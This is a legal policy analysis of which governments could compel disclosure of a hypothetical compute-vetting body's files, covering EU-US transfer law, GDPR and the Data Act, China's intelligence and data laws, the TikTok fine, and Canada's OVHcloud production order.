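In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limited signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate and gave Europeans a new way to complain about it. A civil liberties officer in the intelligence director's office investigates each complaint, and a Data Protection Review Court can review the officer's decision, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an American watchdog. The Commission relied on these changes when it adopted a third adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

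Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who later chaired the inquiry that questioned Microsoft and AWS, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). Latombe argued that the new review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

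The General Court rejected the whole claim on 3 September 2025. It accepted the rules protecting the review court's judges, even though the executive had issued them without an act of Congress, and it held that judicial review after bulk collection was enough. It judged the framework on the facts of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it. The judgment is therefore weak evidence about the American oversight system after President Trump returned to office.

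Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The Court had not ruled when Duball reported on the case on 19 November 2026. A commentator quoted by Euronews (2025) noted that the Court had struck down both EU-US adequacy decisions it had examined.

Two of the American institutions behind the framework have lost much of their independence. The executive order encouraged PCLOB to check each year that the complaints system was working. In January 2025 Trump fired the board's Democratic members, which left it with one member, Beth Williams, and without the quorum it needs to act as a board. A spokesperson told Nextgov that the board still issues staff reports under rules the full board adopted in October 2024 (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). Williams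 is the only member who appears in the 2026 announcements on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, including one about her July meeting with the EU's justice commissioner to discuss the framework.

Two of the dismissed members sued. The federal appeals court in Washington put their case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a related one (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). Their case was apparently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026) called on the judges to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

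The related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the promises companies make when they join the framework. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the FTC's commissioners without cause. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, published *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* the same day. It counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's adequacy decision and called on the Commission to withdraw the decision. On 31 July the chair of the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affected the framework, in a letter titled *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus 2026). According to Duball, a Commission official told a privacy conference in November that this assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the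 framework.

The official's distinction matters for a vetting body because its main concern is government access. Christakis, Propp and Swire give the most detailed defence of that part of the framework in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They argue that *Slaughter* limits what Congress can do to protect officials from dismissal, whereas a Justice Department regulation protects the review court's judges. The Supreme Court held in earlier cases that the executive must obey its own regulations while they are in force. All three recommended this design in 2022, so they have some stake in it.

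That argument is unlikely to persuade noyb, which objects that a president can change an executive order at any moment. Both points are correct but incomplete. The appeal may depend on whether Europeans need a protection that the president cannot withdraw, or whether it is enough, as Christakis and colleagues suggest, for the Commission to make its decision conditional on the regulation staying in place. Lawyers still contest the arrangement partly because it uses an executive order instead of a statute, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law.

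If a court struck down the framework only because of the FTC, exporters could switch to contractual clauses, which do not depend on that agency. A ruling against the American complaints system would be more serious, because exporters who use the clauses rely on the same safeguards against surveillance.

### Foreign orders under Article 48

Adequacy decisions and contractual clauses govern transfers that an organisation chooses to make, while Article 48 of the GDPR covers orders from foreign courts and authorities. Such an order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A Belgian court would therefore not enforce an American subpoena against a body in Brussels, and the body could tell the prosecutor to ask the Belgian authorities for the records.

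The article is weaker than a complete ban because it leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer available. In guidance completed in 2025, the European Data Protection Board explained that an organisation may answer a foreign order if it has a legal basis for disclosing the data and a ground for sending it abroad. The order itself provides neither. An American statute does not count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, which recognises only obligations in EU or member-state law.

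A body that disclosed a file without such grounds would risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its lawyers could cite that risk to an American judge, but the judge would weigh it under the ordinary rules of comity. In *Finjan v. Zscaler*, a 2019 patent dispute, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered a company to produce a British employee's emails despite its objection under the GDPR, which then applied in Britain. A body with no staff or property in America could ignore such an order more safely than one with a Washington office.

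The EU and the United States opened talks in 2019 on an agreement of the kind the CLOUD Act allows. Such an agreement could satisfy Article 48 for the orders it covered, and so remove one of the European cloud supplier's reasons to refuse them.

### Company files and the Data Act

These rules apply only to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. That includes shareholders' passports and an analyst's suspicion that a named director is a front for someone else. It also includes personal information in business records. In April 2025 the Court of Justice held that the name, signature and contact details of a person who signs for a company are personal data. The Court has also limited public access to registers of companies' owners, and it again addressed the conflict between transparency and privacy in its September 2026 *Jautiva* judgment on shareholder information.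 *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026) examines that judgment.

The GDPR protects personal data, but much of what the US government would want is about companies. The GDPR does not protect the fact that a Singapore firm rents 2,000 H100s, the name of the Shenzhen company that owns the firm, or the firm's stated purpose for the chips. The body could black out every person's name and still give an export official most of the information they wanted.

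Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, appears to provide the missing protection. It requires cloud companies to take measures against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. As under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without an agreement, if the order would create a legal conflict, the company may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to give reasons, including why it is proportionate. A court there must also be able to review the company's objection and take account of the interests that European law protects.

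American search warrants would probably meet most of these conditions, since they have to describe what officers are looking for and a judge has to find probable cause. A grand jury subpoena is less likely to meet them because it usually gives no reasons. The company can ask its national authorities for an opinion, and may refuse the order if the authorities find that the conditions are not met or do not reply within a month.

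Article 32 binds "providers of data processing services", essentially companies that rent out computing resources on demand. A vetting body would be a customer of such a company, so Article 32 would apply if an American prosecutor demanded the body's files from its European cloud supplier, but not if the prosecutor sent the same demand to the body itself. Article 32 also generally covers the compute providers whose customers the body vets, so a record could lose this protection when it moves from a provider's system to the body.

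EU law alone gives the body's files on companies little protection against a foreign order addressed to the body. A host state could close this gap with its own secrecy law, and France's blocking statute already covers commercial information more broadly.

### A one-word verdict on a named director

The body might try to avoid these problems by sending only its conclusions. Suppose Anna Keller, a fictional director of a Frankfurt company, wants to rent compute for the company. The body's analysts in Brussels decide that she is probably holding her shares for someone in Shenzhen. The body then sends the US Commerce Department only her name and the word "failed".

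The message is personal data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were information about the candidate. A judgment about Keller's reliability is likewise information about Keller. Sending the message is also a transfer, because the European Data Protection Board treats a disclosure as one if an organisation subject to the GDPR makes personal data available to a separate organisation outside the EU. Short messages are not exempt, and encryption would not help because the department has to read the verdict.

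The body would then need a legal ground for the transfer. The Data Privacy Framework covers only transfers to organisations that have joined it, and the Commerce Department, which administers it for the United States, is not one of them. Standard contractual clauses would require the department to accept duties under European law, which it is unlikely to do. Keller could consent, but consent must be freely given, and hers would be questionable if she could not rent the chips without it.

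The EU's transfer rules make an exception for transfers that are necessary for important reasons of public interest. EU or member-state law must recognise that interest, so American export policy is not enough. The EU does control exports of sensitive technology itself, and a host state could pass a law making this kind of cooperation a public interest. The body would want that law in place before it sent its first verdict, because regulators interpret the exception narrowly and would be suspicious of its routine use.

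Replacing Keller's name with a reference number would probably not solve the problem. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. But the Commerce Department could ask the compute provider for the name of the person who placed the order.

A better solution is to send a finding about the company. A statement such as "This customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China" generally contains no personal data, and it gives the fact that matters under the November 2026 export rule. The body would have to take care with one-person firms and companies named after their owners. The department would probably then ask how the analysts knew, and the body would have to resist answering.

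### Europe's own orders

A vetting body based in the EU would also face demands from European authorities. Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let a prosecutor or judge in one member state send an order for electronic evidence directly to a service provider in another, wherever the data is stored, though Denmark does not take part. The regulation covers communications services, domain-name and internet-address services, and other online services that let users communicate or that have data storage as a defining feature. It also applies to foreign companies that offer these services in the EU, and a companion directive requires them to name an office or representative there to receive orders.

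The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare a request. Prosecutors can demand subscriber details for any criminal offence. A judge must approve orders for the contents of messages or files, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Providers that disobey face fines of up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

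When an order seeks content, or most data about who communicated with whom, the authorities in the provider's country usually receive a copy. They can refuse the order if the data has an immunity or privilege under their law, if disclosure would manifestly breach a fundamental right, or if the person has already been tried for the same conduct. They can also refuse if the conduct is not a crime in their country, unless it is one of certain listed serious offences. Separately, the provider can object that complying would break the law of a country outside the EU, and a court in the state that issued the order then decides.

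As with the American Stored Communications Act, a vetting body's main files would probably fall outside the regulation, though a message portal might bring the body partly within it. The regulation plainly covers the body's cloud and email suppliers. Investigators should normally address the organisation that controls the data, but they can go straight to the supplier if approaching that organisation might harm the investigation, and they can tell the supplier to keep the order secret from the organisation.

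This limits how well a host state can protect the body's records. Suppose Belgium gave them a legal privilege like the one that protects lawyers' correspondence. If the body used a cloud company whose European representative was in Ireland, a French judge's order would go to Ireland, and the Irish authorities would consider privileges under Irish law. The body would have to consider where its suppliers are legally based as carefully as where to base itself.

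European investigators can still obtain files that the regulation does not cover. Belgian police can search the body's offices under Belgian law. A French investigating judge can use a European Investigation Order to ask Belgium to collect the evidence. Belgium normally has 30 days to accept the request and 90 more to carry it out. Ireland is outside that system, so investigators elsewhere in the EU would need a slower treaty request to search a body in Dublin.

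Data protection law itself gives more people access to the files. The national regulator can enter the body's premises and inspect any personal data it needs for an investigation. Keller could ask for a copy of what the body holds about her, including the analysts' suspicions, unless disclosure would harm other people's rights or national law provides an exception.

In some cases the body would have to report information without being asked. The EU's sanctions on Russia require people and organisations to give national authorities any information that would help enforce the sanctions within two weeks, subject to protections such as lawyers' confidentiality. An analyst who traced a customer to a sanctioned Russian businessman would have to tell the Belgian authorities, even if the body's charter promised to release only conclusions.

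## China: the 2017 National Intelligence Law

Many of a vetting body's files would concern Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, and the Chinese government would have reasons to read them. Officials outside China usually cite the National Intelligence Law when they explain why they would not trust a Chinese organisation with sensitive records. The law's most quoted article contains no procedure for obtaining records.

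### What the law requires

The standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passed the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* on 27 June 2017 and amended it in April 2018. Article 7, one of the law's general provisions, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about that work.

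Article 14 lets agencies doing lawful intelligence work invoke this general duty. They may ask organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", in the translation by China Justice Observer (2020), a website on Chinese law. The site translates the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, as "require", but it can also mean "request", and English translators have used both.

Neither article defines "support" or "assistance", or mentions data. They do not require an officer to get a judge's approval, put the request in writing or explain why the help is necessary. Article 10 allows the agencies to work inside and outside China, but the law does not specify whether a Chinese citizen in Geneva must help them.

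The law gives some protection to people who cooperate, but none to people who refuse. Article 7 provides protection in general terms, Article 23 covers helpers and their close relatives whose safety is at risk, and Article 25 provides compensation for losses. Under Article 28, the police can detain someone who obstructs intelligence work for up to 15 days, and prosecutors can bring charges if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law does not specify whether a polite refusal counts as obstruction.

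The law's remedies are weak. Articles 8 and 19 require the agencies to respect human rights and not to infringe the lawful interests of citizens and organisations. Under Article 27, anyone can report an abuse to a higher-level intelligence agency or another government department, which must investigate. Someone who receives an American subpoena can ask a judge to cancel it, but the Chinese law provides no equivalent.

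Other Chinese laws impose clearer duties than Article 7. The 2014 Counterespionage Law required organisations to provide information to investigators and added that they "may not refuse to do so" (China Justice Observer's translation). The legislature kept this duty when it revised the law in 2023, and it widened the definition of espionage to include stealing or illegally providing any document or data related to national security, according to China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023). Article 35 of the Data Security Law, which took effect in 2021, requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security officers collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. An organisation that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Chinese officers who wanted a file from a vetting body in Shanghai probably would not need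 Article 7 to demand it.

### The dispute over Article 7

On the broad reading, Article 7 lets the intelligence agencies demand help from any Chinese person or company anywhere. Within a month of the law's passage, Tanner (2017) warned in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that it created "ill-defined and open-ended" security obligations. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, treats cooperation as a requirement for "all Chinese everywhere". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) was more cautious, warning in a notice to businesses that China's security laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist intelligence work.

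The narrow reading became prominent when several governments were deciding whether to let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, supply their 5G networks. In May 2018 Huawei gave the US Federal Communications Commission an opinion it had commissioned from Zhong Lun, a large Beijing law firm. Two Zhong Lun partners argued that Chinese law did not let the authorities order a manufacturer to build secret access into its equipment, and that the National Intelligence Law did not extend to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. They relied on the phrase "in accordance with the law" and on the protections in Articles 8 and 19. Clifford Chance, a London law firm, reviewed the opinion for Huawei but said its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law, which foreign firms may not practise.

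Mannheimer Swartling, a Swedish law firm, reached a different view in a note on its website in January 2019. It found no explicit geographical limit in the law and thought the duty could apply to Chinese citizens living abroad. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, criticised the Zhong Lun opinion that year. His main objection was that the opinion examined what the statutes authorise rather than whether a Chinese company could resist a government that wanted its help.

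The Chinese government rejects the broad reading. In February 2019 a foreign ministry spokesperson called it one-sided and pointed to Article 8. The next month Li Keqiang, then the premier, said China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and would not. A longer official statement denies that China asks companies for data stored in other countries "by installing 'backdoors' or by violating local laws". As worded, the denial covers only two methods. If an analyst read a file at work and described it to an intelligence officer while visiting China, she would not be installing a backdoor, though she would probably be breaking the host state's law.

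Several specialists think the law's exact wording matters little. Cohen writes in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that China's secret police are free to ignore any law when they think it desirable. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, describes the law as putting existing practice in writing. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who translates Chinese laws, titled a 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*. Chinese officials can withhold a licence, open a tax inspection or stop an executive from leaving the country without needing Article 7.

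This last view is the most persuasive, and it gives a vetting body little reassurance. Huawei's lawyers may well be right that Article 7 is too vague to give the state power to seize records. But a narrow statute protects an organisation only if the organisation can hold the government to it, and the National Intelligence Law provides no independent judge to enforce its limits. The duty of secrecy also makes it hard to find out how the law has been used, because a company that told anyone about an agency's request for data would be breaking Article 7.

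### Chinese limits on giving data to foreign governments

Chinese law makes it easy for China's own agencies to obtain records but hard for foreign ones. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, from the same year, applies the same rule to personal information. Together they form a blocking statute much wider than Article 48 of the GDPR, because they cover company records as well as personal data and apply even if the organisation wants to cooperate.

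An organisation that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and can lose its business licence. Serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. American judges thought the penalties the three Chinese banks feared were speculative, but a small vetting body with foreign staff would have more reason to fear punishment than a state-owned bank.

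Both articles concern data stored in China, so they would not cover a copy of a shareholder list that a customer had already sent to Geneva. They also name only judicial and law enforcement bodies, and a private vetting body is neither. A Chinese company could therefore argue that it may send its papers to the vetting body without approval. The argument would be weaker if the body's published purpose was to answer questions from the US Commerce Department, which has its own export enforcement agents. Chinese officials might then treat the body as a way around the approval requirement.

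Reporting a conclusion about a customer could also create legal risk in China, even if no file left the country. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organisations to carry out or help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and it lets the companies sue. The NCSC warned American firms in China that they could face penalties for actions Beijing believes assist foreign sanctions. If the vetting body told the Commerce Department that a customer's ultimate parent was headquartered in Shenzhen, the customer could lose its access to chips, and a Chinese court might well regard the report as help with a discriminatory measure.

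### The TikTok decision

Ireland's privacy regulator came close to ruling on the reach of these laws in a case about TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok stored European users' data on servers in the United States and Singapore, and later Malaysia, but ByteDance staff in China could open some of it remotely. The Data Protection Commission (2025) examined the access that took place between July 2020 and May 2023. China has no EU adequacy decision, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses, with encryption and access controls as extra safeguards. After *Schrems II*, it had to check whether Chinese law would undermine those protections.

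In its own assessment, described in the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), TikTok acknowledged that the National Intelligence Law does not clearly define "support, assist and cooperate". It also acknowledged that China's rules on official access to data are less precise than EU standards and fall short of them, and that the country's data protection authorities do not oversee the national security agencies. TikTok nevertheless maintained that the law, properly read, did not require organisations to hand over personal information.

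TikTok's main defence was that data on a server in Singapore is under Singapore's sovereignty. It argued that a Chinese officer who ordered an employee in Beijing to open the data would be compelling an act in Singapore, that Chinese law gives the authorities no power to do this, and that they would have to ask Singapore for mutual legal assistance instead. It compared this to China's ban on foreign authorities collecting evidence in China. Microsoft had made much the same argument about its emails in Dublin.

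If TikTok is right, a vetting body could protect its files from China by storing them elsewhere, even if some of its analysts worked in Beijing. TikTok supported its argument with reports from Xu Ke, a Chinese law professor, and the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners. Xu knew of no case in which Chinese authorities had compelled anyone in China to disclose data stored abroad. Clifford Chance, which had reviewed Huawei's opinion, also reported seeing none. TikTok submitted all three reports in its defence, and the Fangda lawyer who vouched for its assessment had been hired to help prepare it. Chinese secrecy rules also limit how much a professor or a law firm would hear about intelligence requests.

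The regulator was not persuaded, noting that when staff in China opened the data, computers in China processed it, wherever the servers were. It found that TikTok had not adequately assessed Chinese law and practice, and so could not show that its safeguards gave Europeans essentially equivalent protection. In May 2025 it announced fines of €530 million, of which €485 million was for the transfers and €45 million was for failing to tell users about the access from China in TikTok's 2021 privacy policy. It also ordered TikTok to comply within six months or suspend the transfers.

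A defence that depends on where data is stored is weak if the company is mistaken about the location. According to the Data Protection Commission's announcement (2025), TikTok had told the regulator throughout the inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, but in February 2025 it discovered that some of the data had been on servers there. TikTok told the regulator in April and said that it had deleted the data. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July.

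TikTok appealed, and on 3 June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the findings that it had broken the law. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the judge held that the regulator did not need to examine Chinese law independently, because a gap in TikTok's assessment was enough. The case is therefore poor evidence that Article 7 has a broad reach, but it is better evidence about who bears the burden of proof. A European organisation that gives people in China access to personal data must be able to show that the data is safe from the Chinese authorities, and TikTok could not do so despite its size and legal resources.

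The penalties are less settled. The judge found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider another expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures made no difference. The court cancelled the orders on future transfers and told the regulator to reconsider them. RTÉ reported that the transfers had continued throughout the appeal because the High Court suspended the ban in November 2025 and the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026. According to *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), the transfers can continue while the regulator decides.

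The June ruling confirmed only that the regulator could impose fines and left the amount for later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), though Stanciuc also reported that the court had left the €530 million fine standing. On 29 July the High Court referred four questions about how to set GDPR fines to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. The EU court will answer them before the Irish court decides how much TikTok must pay.

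### A Chinese seat, member or analyst

If a vetting body had its seat in Beijing or Shanghai, Chinese government officers could use the Counterespionage Law or Article 35 of the Data Security Law to obtain its files, and the body could not tell its foreign customers that they had done so. It would also need permission to show an American official the evidence behind a conclusion.

Hong Kong is a less obvious case because the National Intelligence Law does not apply there. The mainland data laws do not apply either, so a body in Hong Kong would also lack the protection of Articles 36 and 41 against American demands. But under the national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020, the Hong Kong police can obtain court orders for information. A mainland security office in the city, which the local courts do not control, can also take over serious cases and apply mainland criminal procedure.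 A 2024 Hong Kong law extended the definition of state secrets to some economic and technological information, which might include how a Chinese AI company obtains its chips.

Even if the body were based outside China, Chinese officials could ask a member such as Alibaba Cloud for anything the body had sent it. The simplest precaution would be for the body to send members only its conclusions about their own customers. A Chinese member's representative on the governing board would also see budgets, priorities and perhaps disputed cases. The board would have to leave individual files to the staff, and the same rule should apply to American members.

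An office in China would put employees at risk. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies' owners and business partners for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The authorities later fined the firm about $1.5 million for unapproved statistical investigations. The last of the detained employees were released in March 2025. Mintz routinely traced who owned Chinese companies, as the vetting body would. The body could do some of this work from abroad, although several Chinese databases of company records cut back foreign users' access in 2023.

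Staff outside China who are Chinese citizens, or have family there, are harder to plan for, because an officer can put pressure on their relatives whether or not Article 7 applies abroad. Refusing to hire anyone with such ties would be unfair, and often illegal where it amounted to discrimination by ethnic origin. It would also exclude many of the people best able to read Chinese shareholder records. It would be better to limit each analyst to assigned files, log each access, require two people to approve an export, and block access from within China. These measures would also help if an American analyst received a subpoena or a Swiss analyst took a bribe.

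### Why each side might reject the other's seat

American regulators would have two worries about a body with its seat in China or Hong Kong. The first is that its files would show which customers the United States suspected, and a leak would give those customers time to reorganise. The second is that someone might tamper with its conclusions. If an intelligence officer persuaded an analyst to approve a front company, the Commerce Department would receive the same short statement as for an honest customer, and it could not check the file without Chinese approval. The narrow reading of Article 7 does not help with this even if it is correct, because a regulator must decide whether to rely on the body before anyone can prove that an officer has approached it.

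A similar dispute over company audits suggests how the United States might respond. For years Chinese authorities stopped American regulators from inspecting the working papers of accounting firms in China, even though investors relied on those firms' audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law threatening to remove the companies from American stock exchanges. In 2022 China let the inspectors examine complete papers in Hong Kong. The United States waited years for access to audit papers, but it would probably be less patient about advanced chips.

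Chinese customers would have equally good reasons to reject a body based in the United States, since neither a grand jury nor the Commerce Department would need probable cause to demand its files. An analyst's mistaken suspicion in those files might help put an innocent company on an American trade blacklist. A Chinese company might also fear its own government, which could ask why it had given ownership papers to an organisation under American control.

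A Chinese developer that needed chips badly enough might still apply. Its lawyers would probably advise it to apply through a Singapore subsidiary, send that subsidiary's papers, and say as little as possible about the parent company in Shenzhen. The analysts would then lack the information they most needed to decide whether the November 2026 export rule applied.

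## OVHcloud: a Canadian court reaches records in France

In September 2025 a judge in Ottawa ordered OVHcloud, the largest French cloud company, to give customer records to Canadian police. OVHcloud had relied on a French law, in place since 1968, that forbids giving records to foreign authorities. A similar law might therefore not protect the records of a vetting body located in a third country as a compromise between American regulators, who might distrust one in Shanghai, and Chinese customers, who might distrust one in Washington.

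### One order, two companies

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force, wanted to know who was using four IP addresses that belonged to OVHcloud servers in France, Britain and Australia. On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice issued a production order, which requires the recipient to hand over documents or data in its "possession or control". The order named both the French parent company, OVH Groupe SA, and its Canadian subsidiary, Hébergement OVH Inc.

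David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands for user data, describes the case in detail in *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), on the blog privacylawyer.ca. In a national security investigation, the police asked for subscriber information and metadata (data about communications, such as when someone connected), but not for the contents of communications. A vetting body would hold similar information about who is behind a rented server.

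The parent company is headquartered in Roubaix, France, and has no physical presence in Canada. Its Montreal subsidiary runs servers in Canada but has no technical access to the parent's data, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*, which draws on court documents. The subsidiary accepted that Canadian courts had power over it but said it did not have the records. The parent denied that Canadian courts had power over it and said French law forbade it to comply. It had preserved the records and was ready to release them if Canada requested them from France under the countries' mutual legal assistance treaty.

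Justice Heather Perkins-McVey refused to cancel the order on 25 September 2025. She had to decide whether the subsidiary controlled the data, whether the court had power over the parent, whether French law protected the data, whether the police had to use the treaty, and whether to use her discretion to cancel or change the order.

### Control through a subsidiary

On control, Perkins-McVey found that the subsidiary had enough connection to the records to justify the original order. The subsidiary had once given Canadian police subscriber information about an IP address in Germany, and it had been able to have data preserved. OVHcloud replied that its foreign affiliate had chosen to help in the German case and that no blocking statute had prevented it.

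Fraser objects that this shows cooperation, not control, and he is probably right. An employee in Montreal who asks a colleague in Roubaix for a record has no right to demand it. The judge also cited a 2025 Quebec decision that required TD Bank, a Canadian bank, to produce records held by a foreign subsidiary. But a parent can usually appoint and instruct its subsidiary's directors, and a subsidiary has no such power over its parent. Fraser concludes that Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies would now be prudent to refuse informal help to the police, which would slow ordinary investigations.

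### Virtual presence, from Craigslist to OVHcloud

The judge based the court's power over the parent on *British Columbia (Attorney General) v. Brecknell*, a 2018 decision about Craigslist, the classified-ads website based in San Francisco. The RCMP wanted the details of a user whose post they had linked to an offence in British Columbia. Craigslist had no office in Canada but said it would provide the data if the police brought a production order. Two lower courts refused to issue one, as Schmidt of the law firm Bennett Jones explains, but the province's Court of Appeal disagreed.

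Revue de droit criminel's *Une ordonnance de communication n'a aucun effet extraterritorial* (2018) reproduces much of the judgment. The Court of Appeal started with the wording of Canada's Criminal Code, which lets a judge order "a person" to produce documents. It accepted that the person must be in Canada, but held that a company can be in several places at once. The court found that Craigslist was present in British Columbia because it brought local buyers and sellers together and earned money from them. It considered the distinction between this virtual presence and a physical one "formalistic and artificial".

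Once Craigslist counted as present, the location of its records no longer mattered. The Criminal Code requires the person to possess or control a document, but does not specify where. The court noted that companies may store data abroad simply because storage is cheaper there, and it doubted that Parliament had meant police powers to depend on where a company keeps its data.

The court also considered an argument close to Microsoft's about its emails in Dublin, that a production order makes the company carry out a police search in another country. It answered that the order operates on a person in Canada. Difficulty in enforcing an order might be a reason not to make one, but neither that difficulty nor the existence of a treaty with the United States removed the court's power to do so. The judges added that the treaty might not have worked. Congress had not yet overridden the Second Circuit's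 Microsoft ruling with the CLOUD Act, so if Craigslist kept the data outside the United States, that ruling might have prevented a Californian court from ordering the company to produce it.

Other Canadian courts have mostly ruled the same way. Alberta's appeal court followed *Brecknell* in 2022 in a case about Facebook data. The Federal Court extended it in 2023 to orders that require companies to assist Canada's intelligence service, as Fraser reported. In Quebec, the Superior Court required Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to give data stored abroad to Montreal police, according to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*. A Newfoundland judge ruled the opposite way soon after *Brecknell*, in the online extortion case described in *Extra territorial production orders a rejoinder from Newfoundland*.

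Craigslist, Facebook and the company in the intelligence case had all been willing to cooperate, so the judges heard few arguments from companies that wanted to resist. Fraser predicted in 2023 that it would be some time before anyone made those arguments in court, but OVHcloud made them less than two years later and lost. Perkins-McVey pointed out that OVHcloud operates data centers in Canada and that its website presents the group as a unified global business. Since the subsidiary runs the Canadian servers, she was partly attributing the subsidiary's activities to the parent.

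### The French blocking statute

France's blocking statute began as protection for shipping companies. The 1968 text, in the archives of the Sénat, covers only information about sea transport and requires anyone who receives a foreign demand for such information to tell the minister for merchant shipping. In 1980, largely in response to American lawsuits, Parliament extended the law to economic, commercial, industrial, financial and technical information.

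The law now contains two prohibitions. French citizens and residents, and the managers and staff of companies based in France, may not give such information to foreign public authorities if this could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. The law also bars anyone from requesting, looking for or disclosing it as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, except as treaties and other laws allow. An individual who breaks the law faces up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company faces a fine of up to €90,000.

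In 2022 the French government tightened the procedure. A company that receives a foreign demand must now report it to SISSE, the economy ministry's economic security service, which gives an opinion on whether the law applies. SISSE wrote in May 2024, and again in more detail in January 2025, that it would be illegal for OVHcloud to give the data directly to the RCMP.

Canada's Criminal Code lets a judge cancel or change a production order if the law otherwise protects the data from disclosure. Perkins-McVey accepted the French government's view that the blocking statute applied. But she gave it little weight because France rarely enforces it, she saw no real risk of prosecution, and courts in other countries had treated it as an "empty vessel".

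The statute's history supports her view of enforcement. The best-known conviction dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had sought information for a lawsuit in California. In 1987, in a case about the crash of a French-built plane, the US Supreme Court held that the statute did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. England's Court of Appeal reached a similar result in 2013, partly because it thought prosecution in France unlikely.

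A judge can accept that the French law is valid and still give it little weight under comity, because a company that will never be prosecuted suffers little by breaking it. If the text of the law were enough, a government could shield its companies from every foreign court by passing a statute it never meant to enforce against them. The American judges in the Chinese banks case also looked for past punishments and found none.

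Counting prosecutions is an imperfect way to measure risk, because a law that companies obey produces few of them. OVHcloud also had two letters from the responsible ministry about this exact demand. But it is hard to imagine a French prosecutor charging the country's leading cloud company for giving in to a Canadian court. OVHcloud's case would have been stronger if it could have named one company that France had punished for doing so.

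### The treaty request that France offered to speed up

If Canada had sent France a treaty request, the French authorities could have obtained a French order for the records, and OVHcloud could have obeyed that order without breaking the blocking statute. In February 2025 the French justice ministry promised "accelerated processing" of such a request.

Perkins-McVey ruled that the police did not have to use the treaty, which could be slow and did not prevent them from using a Canadian order instead. This is a reasonable reading of the law. Prosecutors could also have worried that Canada might need separate requests for the servers in Britain and Australia.

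Speed was a weaker reason in this case. According to OVHcloud (2026), French authorities have indicated that they would process a request within weeks. The court ruled seven months after the justice ministry's offer, and the company still had not complied more than 17 months after the offer. The Chinese banks lost partly because China had failed to answer most of the American requests for bank records. The accounts of the OVHcloud case don't suggest that France had a similar history with Canada.

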